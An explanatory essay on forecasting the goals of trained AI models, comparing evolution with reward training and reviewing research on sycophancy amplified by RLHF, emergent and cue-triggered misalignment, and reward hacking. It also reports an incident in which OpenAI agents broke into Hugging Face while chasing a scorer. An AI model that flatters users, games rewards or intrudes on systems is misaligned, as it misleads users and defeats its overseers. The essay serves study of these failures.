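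Byrnes argues against the idea that an automated search will do most of the designing of a general intelligence, as evolution did with the brain. He thinks such searches are best at producing programs that are extremely complicated but take little compute to run. For example, a program that recognizes trucks in photographs has to handle every shape and colour of truck, and it can run thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, but they rest on a few general principles that people can understand, so he expects people to go on writing them.

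He makes an exception for settings such as a network's number of layers or learning rate. Developers often try many values and keep the ones that work best, which resembles selection among genomes. Evolution would also be a better comparison if developers trained systems mainly to be good learners and most of their knowledge and goals came from later experience, because training would then produce something more like a newborn than an adult.

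Byrnes expects developers to start with whatever reward is easy and obvious and continue by trial and error. He thinks it will be very difficult to make the resulting goals match the intended ones, and he doesn't say his version makes AI safer.

His version also shows what the comparison with a child leaves out. Developers choose the reward in AI training, but neither children nor their parents choose a child's innate rewards. Evolution's record at setting rewards, rather than at updating networks, is therefore still relevant, and it is mixed. An inherited urge to explore must have been useful to our ancestors, but it now keeps people indoors exploring video game worlds. Unlike evolution, developers can look ahead and can change a reward in an afternoon. But they write rewards for situations they can foresee, and the system may meet others.

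Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to an older one in psychology. He thinks evolution mostly shaped how people learn, while Tooby and Cosmides put more weight on inherited, specialized mechanisms and less on learning. He places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Tooby and Cosmides. If much of what people want comes from specialized mechanisms, selection shaped human values fairly directly, and evolution is more informative than Pope allows. Byrnes also accepts that evolution is a good example of the narrower point that a system trained on a reward need not aim to maximize it.

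### Evolving a reward

Researchers have built both levels into simulations. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes simulated creatures that each inherited two networks. An action network controlled the creature's behaviour, and an evaluation network rated how good its situation was. During its life, a creature learned to act in ways that its evaluation network rated highly. Creatures therefore inherited goals as well as behaviour, but only survival and reproduction determined which goals lasted. Populations with both learning and evolution were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one.

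Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a general definition. Suppose a learner with reward function *r* lives in an environment *e* and has a life history *h*, and let *F*(*h*) be its fitness. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness over the range of environments and the possible lives in each:

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\,[F(h)]$$

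The learner tries to get as much *r* as it can, and *F* has no direct effect on what it learns.

In one experiment, a learner lived for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty learner could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave a positive reward when the learner had eaten, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and −0.05 when it was also thirsty, which amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every function that did better than the best purely fitness-based reward included some penalty for thirst. With some other rewards, learners spent so much effort avoiding thirst that they didn't eat often enough.

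A biologist might have predicted a dislike of thirst, but the result of another experiment, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), is harder to guess. The learner, drawn as a bird, lived for 10,000 steps on a grid of three dead-end corridors, each three squares long. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could perceive it only from the same square. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten.

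The researchers considered rewards with two parts, one for having just eaten and one for novelty. The novelty part was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The table shows averages over 200 simulated lives.

| Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| 0 (random movement) | 0 | 60.51 |
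| 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its whole life and did far worse than a bird that moved at random. The best reward weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating. It gave the bird 0.89 for an action it had not taken for ten steps and added 0.147 if the bird had eaten.

The bird's limitations explain this. It learned a model of its world and planned with it, but the model assumed that everything relevant was currently visible. After finding a worm in one place, the bird expected food there again, although the next worm was always somewhere else. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck. A reward for novelty kept it moving through all three corridors, so it found the worms without ever having an accurate idea of where they were.

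The same approach can produce something like play. In a different test, food appeared in boxes only during the second half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalised hunger less while a box was opening, so the learners practised opening empty boxes for the first 10,000 steps and could already open them when food appeared.

Singh and colleagues quote a related result by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. If individuals fully understood how the world works, selection would favour those who just wanted as many descendants as possible. Without that understanding, individuals do better if they value intermediate things such as food and sex. So proxies can arise because a learner is limited, as well as because evolution is crude. Predicting an animal's drives therefore requires knowing both what selection rewards and what the animal is bad at working out.

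A more capable AI system would have less need for proxies of this kind. But the criterion in training is reward, so the most useful goal for a perfectly informed system to have in training would be to get reward. That goal would match the developers' intentions only if the reward did.

### Would evolution find the best reward?

Singh and colleagues searched for good rewards systematically, without a population that reproduced. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) instead let reward functions evolve through births and deaths in a simulated population. The agents moved around a space looking for food. Those with low energy were more likely to die, and those with high energy were more likely to reproduce. Each child inherited its parent's reward function with small random changes (and occasionally large ones), then learned by reinforcement during its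 own life.

The reward function had one weight for food and one for movement. Moving used energy, so the researchers expected a positive weight for food and a negative one for movement. The food weight started at random values and became positive, as expected. The movement weight ended up either slightly negative or strongly positive. The positive movement weights surprised the researchers because an agent rewarded for moving can be too active and search for food inefficiently.

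When they added less nutritious or poisonous food, the weights for those foods evolved less stably than the weight for normal food. Similarly, in real organisms, the effects of strong selection are easier to predict than those of weak selection. Here, though, the unpredictable outcome was a reward function, which could then lead to different learned habits.

People who choose a reward by hand can make mistakes too. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that could eat, move and mate, and rewarded them for energy, which the agents needed to survive. The agents learned correctly from this reward, but it covered only energy, so they lost interest in mating. Learning therefore worked against evolution until the researchers rewarded mating as well.

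### Which concepts are available

Samuelson and Swinkels's ideal individual would need to know what a descendant is to want descendants. Pope thinks this explains why evolution could not have made humans value genetic fitness. None of our early ancestors had the concept of genetic fitness, so they could not differ in how strongly they valued it. Selection therefore lacked the variation that Lewontin's first condition requires.

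Turner made the same argument about learning. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, a person who never thinks about genetic fitness can't come to value it through reward. In principle, a genome could build in the concept from birth, but it would have to specify a model of heredity without help from anything in an ancestral human's experience. A concept of food is much easier to acquire because people encounter food every day.

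A language model, by contrast, starts reinforcement learning after training on a huge amount of text about honest advice, working software and people who need help. It can usually describe what its developers want, so it has some representation of the intended goal. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the influence of that representation instead of having to create it.

The earlier example of a coin at a fork, where a cue's influence grows with the square of its strength, can make this argument more exact. Suppose the bias towards the right has a strength of 1 and training stops when the agent goes right 98 per cent of the time. The designer then moves the coin to the left:

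| Strength of the coin cue | How often the agent goes to the coin after the move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 92% |

All four agents behave the same way in training. A strength of zero corresponds to genetic fitness among our ancestors, because the weight on the coin never changes, no matter how large the reward or how long the training. At a strength of 2, the agent mostly learns the intended goal, even though no training example required it to. If pretraining, the earlier learning from text, makes the intended concept strong, developers might get the goal they want from a reward that doesn't fully specify it.

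But the result depends on the relative strength of the two cues. A language model also learns concepts of flattery, cheating, high scores and looking competent from human writing, so pretraining makes many goals possible to learn besides the intended one. If the model represents a user's approval more clearly than a user's interests, the same arithmetic favours approval. Nobody can yet measure these strengths in a large network confidently enough to fill in such a table.

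Another objection is that people can understand a concept without being motivated by it. Many biologists use contraception even though they understand genetic fitness very well. On Pope's account, this is because people usually learn the concept at school, when they already have strong values, and no reward circuit responds to thinking about it. But learning a concept late can't be the whole explanation, because some people first hear about carbon emissions as adults and then devote their lives to reducing them. They presumably came to care about emissions because the concept connected with things they already cared about, such as their children or the natural world.

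A language model could likewise describe honesty accurately even if honesty has little effect on what it does. To predict text, it has to represent the motives of honest and dishonest people, which it can do without sharing them. A concept becomes a goal only if it influences the model's choices, and reinforcement learning strengthens that influence only if the concept already affects those choices or the updates can connect it to them. A correct description of the intended goal is therefore weak evidence that the model has it. The model's behavior when honesty is rewarded less than flattery would be better evidence, provided the model can't tell it is being tested.

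## How well the goals of trained models have been forecast

Flattery is the clearest case of a forecast that came true. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that theory had predicted for decades that AI systems would learn to seek users' approval rather than what benefits them.

### When training increases flattery

Companies often train chatbots on the scores of a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's mistake. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is the usual technical word for flattery.)

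In their idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*<sup>*kr*</sup> and rescales the results to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and *k* is how hard training pushes towards high reward. Suppose every answer that agrees with the mistake earns *r*<sub>A</sub>, every correction earns *r*<sub>C</sub>, and the chatbot agreed with probability *p* before training. Afterwards it agrees with probability

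$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{k r_A}}{p\,e^{k r_A} + (1-p)\,e^{k r_C}}$$

This is the replicator equation with *e*<sup>*kr*</sup> in place of the average number of offspring. If the chatbot agreed 20 per cent of the time and *k* is 2, the rate rises to 40 per cent when agreement scores half a point more than correction, and falls to 8 per cent when it scores half a point less. Real scores vary within each group. When *k* is small, the rate moves towards the group with the higher average score, but when *k* is large, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh the rest.

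Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score answers higher for agreeing with a user's mistake than for correcting it. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

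The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers flattered the user more often where the reward model tended to score agreement above correction, and less often where it tended to do the reverse. The researchers had measured this tendency on another model's answers, so they were predicting the chatbot's results from separate data.

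The forecast had to be based on the reward model's scores. A forecast based on the developers' intention not to reward mistakes would have predicted the wrong direction on a third of the prompts. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may reward mistakes because they prefer answers that feel supportive, or because they share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct.

### Is flattery a drive?

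Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a drive like the squirrel's urge to hoard nuts causes the flattery. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded flattery.

The experiment that kept the best of several answers supports the simpler explanation. Flattery increased even though picking an answer doesn't change the chatbot's parameters and so couldn't have created a new drive. But the experiment can't rule out that a drive forms when training does change the parameters.

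The two explanations differ about situations where flattery would not have earned reward. A chatbot with a general drive to flatter would still do so, while one that had learned exactly what the reward favoured would correct the user. Shapira and colleagues also found that a chatbot flattered more after training with PPO than before it. Since agreement scored higher on only a minority of prompts, the habit may have spread from those prompts to others, or the chatbot may have become much more flattering on that minority and slightly less so elsewhere. The researchers give only the overall rate, which fits both possibilities.

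The forecast that training on approval produces flattery has held up well, but this doesn't favor a squirrel-like drive over the other explanation, because both predict flattery. The difference between the explanations matters most for the users Yudkowsky and Soares worry about, such as someone at risk of psychosis, whose conversations may be unlike any the raters judged.

### Insecure code and broad misconduct

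In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published a result that looked much harder to foresee. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller dataset. The dataset contained examples of an assistant writing insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model learned by imitating these examples, with no reward involved.

A model that Betley's team fine-tuned on insecure code went on to write insecure code, which was the obvious forecast. It also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The team called this emergent misalignment.

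The measured rate of the effect depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it was 20 per cent on eight questions the team had picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

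Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, and an AI judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. Any fine-tuning can make a model behave somewhat worse, so they compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code.

The result held up in GPT-4o. Only two of the open models showed a statistically significant effect in both training runs. The table shows how many points worse the models scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

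| Model | Parameters (billions) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven open models did not show the effect. In the three mixed cases, both runs had results in the same direction, but the first run's result was too weak to count, so the runs contradict each other less than they seem to. Two runs are still too few to measure repeatability well.

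Larger models were generally more susceptible, and the effect was consistent only above 200 billion parameters. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen coding model that Betley's team found so susceptible is far smaller.

The training data matters too. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of prompts outside those subjects, respectively. The data need not look harmful, which makes forecasting harder. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.9 per cent of coherent answers were misaligned in a model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 per cent in one fine-tuned on scatological preferences. An earlier study had found 4.0 per cent after training on deliberately bad code. Malicious examples therefore aren't necessarily the cause of a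 misalignment rate of a few per cent, which is why Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison with secure code is useful.

The length of training also changes the outcome. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the open models during training and found that misalignment appeared late, when the models had already learned most of the task. The last copy of Qwen3-235B without a significant effect came from step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. Someone who knew the model and the data could not have predicted whether the finished model would be misaligned without also knowing when training would stop.

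### Forecasting from the training data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone can predict such failures before training. They fine-tuned 17 language models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. A forecaster read part of the dataset and a description of the model, then gave the probability that a particular failure would become clearly more common. The final test used the five most capable models, together with datasets the researchers had held back. The failure became more common in about 22 per cent of these cases.

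Chen and colleagues scored the forecasts partly by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Leading language models that were simply asked for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models forecasting the effects of their own training scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

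A more elaborate system reached 0.80. It uses a language model to inspect the dataset and rate how coherently the examples push towards the failure in question and how strongly they push towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often that failure emerged in earlier training runs and how prone the model being trained already was to it.

This is well above chance but far from reliable. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between each forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Forecasting 22 per cent every time would score about 0.17. The system scored 0.134, only about a fifth lower.

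The system relied almost entirely on one of its two ratings of the data, the rating for general misbehaviour, so it is better at predicting whether a dataset will do damage than what the damage will be. It also learned from the results of fine-tuning 12 weaker models, much as a biologist who knew about the hummingbird's taste receptor could make a better guess about songbirds. Before Betley's experiment, a similar system would have had few such results to learn from.

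Its success is also limited to fine-tuning on 1,000 example answers and to failures that someone had already named. Chen and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, where the system's own actions determine what it learns from.

### Changing one instruction

Misconduct that a model learns in reinforcement learning can also spread to other behaviour. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of reward hacking in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Someone using the behavioural selection model would have forecast the cheating, because it earned reward, but not how far the misconduct would spread.

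Anthropic's team then changed the instructions to permit the cheating, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model could still learn to cheat, but this had much less effect on its behaviour elsewhere.

The cheating and the reward were the same in both cases, but the instructions differed, and the textbook update depends on the situation *s*, which includes the instruction, as well as on the action and the reward. Changing one sentence of the instruction can therefore change which motives fit the rewarded behaviour. Training makes the model more likely to do something a trustworthy assistant would refuse to do if the instruction forbids cheating or doesn't mention it, but something an obedient assistant might do anyway if the instruction permits cheating.

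Schreiber and Goldstein cite a fine-tuning experiment in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. However, targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined this weakness more closely. The researchers fine-tuned models on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the other dishes were safe. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. But 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent were when they told it they were bored on a fishing trip.

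The researchers also trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0 per cent, and it was still 22.3 per cent for a model trained with only 20 per cent insecure code. As when experimenters moved the coin in CoinRun, a small change to the situation exposed misalignment that the usual tests had missed.

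These averages come from three training runs per mixture. The pattern could be stranger on individual questions. When the researchers offered to grant the model one wish, its misconduct sometimes fell as the share of insecure code grew. They trained six models at each of three mixtures to check whether this was chance, and concluded that it was not. It is hard to see how anyone could have forecast this result.

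Models trained with inoculation prompting also still misbehaved in some contexts. The instruction that permitted bad behaviour in training could trigger it later, and so could harmless instructions of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller when the models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably had both features, so its models may be less affected. But Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid's team also found misalignment limited to certain contexts after further training on human feedback.

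### What the Hugging Face agents were trying to do

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people had to infer a motive from the agents' actions. At first, The Decoder reported that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. That motive would have been easy to predict for systems rewarded for passing tests.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains why the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly interested in the scoring program. The agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but they believed that the program would also check how they had obtained them. They went to great lengths to satisfy this check, which didn't exist.

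A coarse forecast would have done well here. A system rewarded in training for high scores can be expected to look for another way to get one when its task is impossible, and many of these agents were given impossible tasks by mistake. The more detailed forecast, that the agents were after the answers, failed because it left out what they believed about the scorer. Even a correct account of a system's goal can give the wrong prediction if the system is mistaken about its situation.

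The agents' goal is also still uncertain. An agent that wanted reward and one that wanted to complete its task could both have taken an interest in the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do. A mixture of motives, including some habit of cooperation, seems to explain their behavior at least as well as a single goal.

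About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents exchanged messages and assigned one another work, so one agent's plan could become the goal of many, and their participation doesn't provide 700 independent tests of such agents' goals.

METR's conclusion has limits too. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They could read the written reasoning of the agents they were investigating, but that may not reveal every influence on a system's behaviour. The investigation also did not cover which parts of training had produced the motives. METR wants AI companies to look into this after serious incidents, and without such work it will be difficult to use an explanation of one attack to forecast the next.

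### Correcting a flaw without having predicted it

Developers may still be able to find and train away a flaw they failed to forecast. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that do this with little human help. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten known failures, including flattery, deception and reward hacking, in small open models.

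Five agents worked for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores on three to five tests and tried again. For all ten failures, the best methods improved the scores on those tests and on another that the agents never saw. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents needed several tests because methods tuned to a single one didn't generalise.

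The study also included 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method but could not test and revise it, so their proposals were in effect forecasts of what would work. They submitted ideas for seven of the failures. For three of those, no idea improved the scores on all the tests without significantly damaging the model's other abilities. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

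Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the people. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. The comparison is still relevant to forecasting, because experts who had written papers on these failures could not reliably predict which training would fix them, while repeated testing found methods that did.

The approach may extend to larger systems. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions, and the best raised the early version's score on a simulated audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version.

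A developer can create a new situation in advance, watch the model fail, return to an earlier copy and change the training. Natural selection can't do this, because it can act on an animal's response to a new food only after the food has helped or harmed the animal. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could go back to a saved copy that had learned at least 90 per cent of the task and showed no significant misalignment, without needing to know in advance when the problem would appear.

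### Situations nobody tested

Developers can correct only the failures that their tests reveal. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the insecure code. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the correction had worked.

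More questions of the same kind would not necessarily help. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a cue that makes a model misbehave 22 per cent of the time. A random sample of 1,000 test conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of including the cue. Over ten million real conversations, the cue would appear about 100 times and cause about 22 cases of misbehaviour.

Developers can improve their forecasts by testing unusual situations, but they can only test the ones they think of. Researchers who knew what was in the training data could easily choose to test fishing trips and Python strings. When a dataset has billions of examples, nobody knows all the cues that might matter.

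Chen, Wen and Kirchner say their own method has the same limit. If a failure is new, or was too minor in earlier models for anyone to build a test for it, the automated researchers have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each test slow and expensive. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also didn't check whether their corrections still work after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, although companies may well continue training a model after fixing a flaw.
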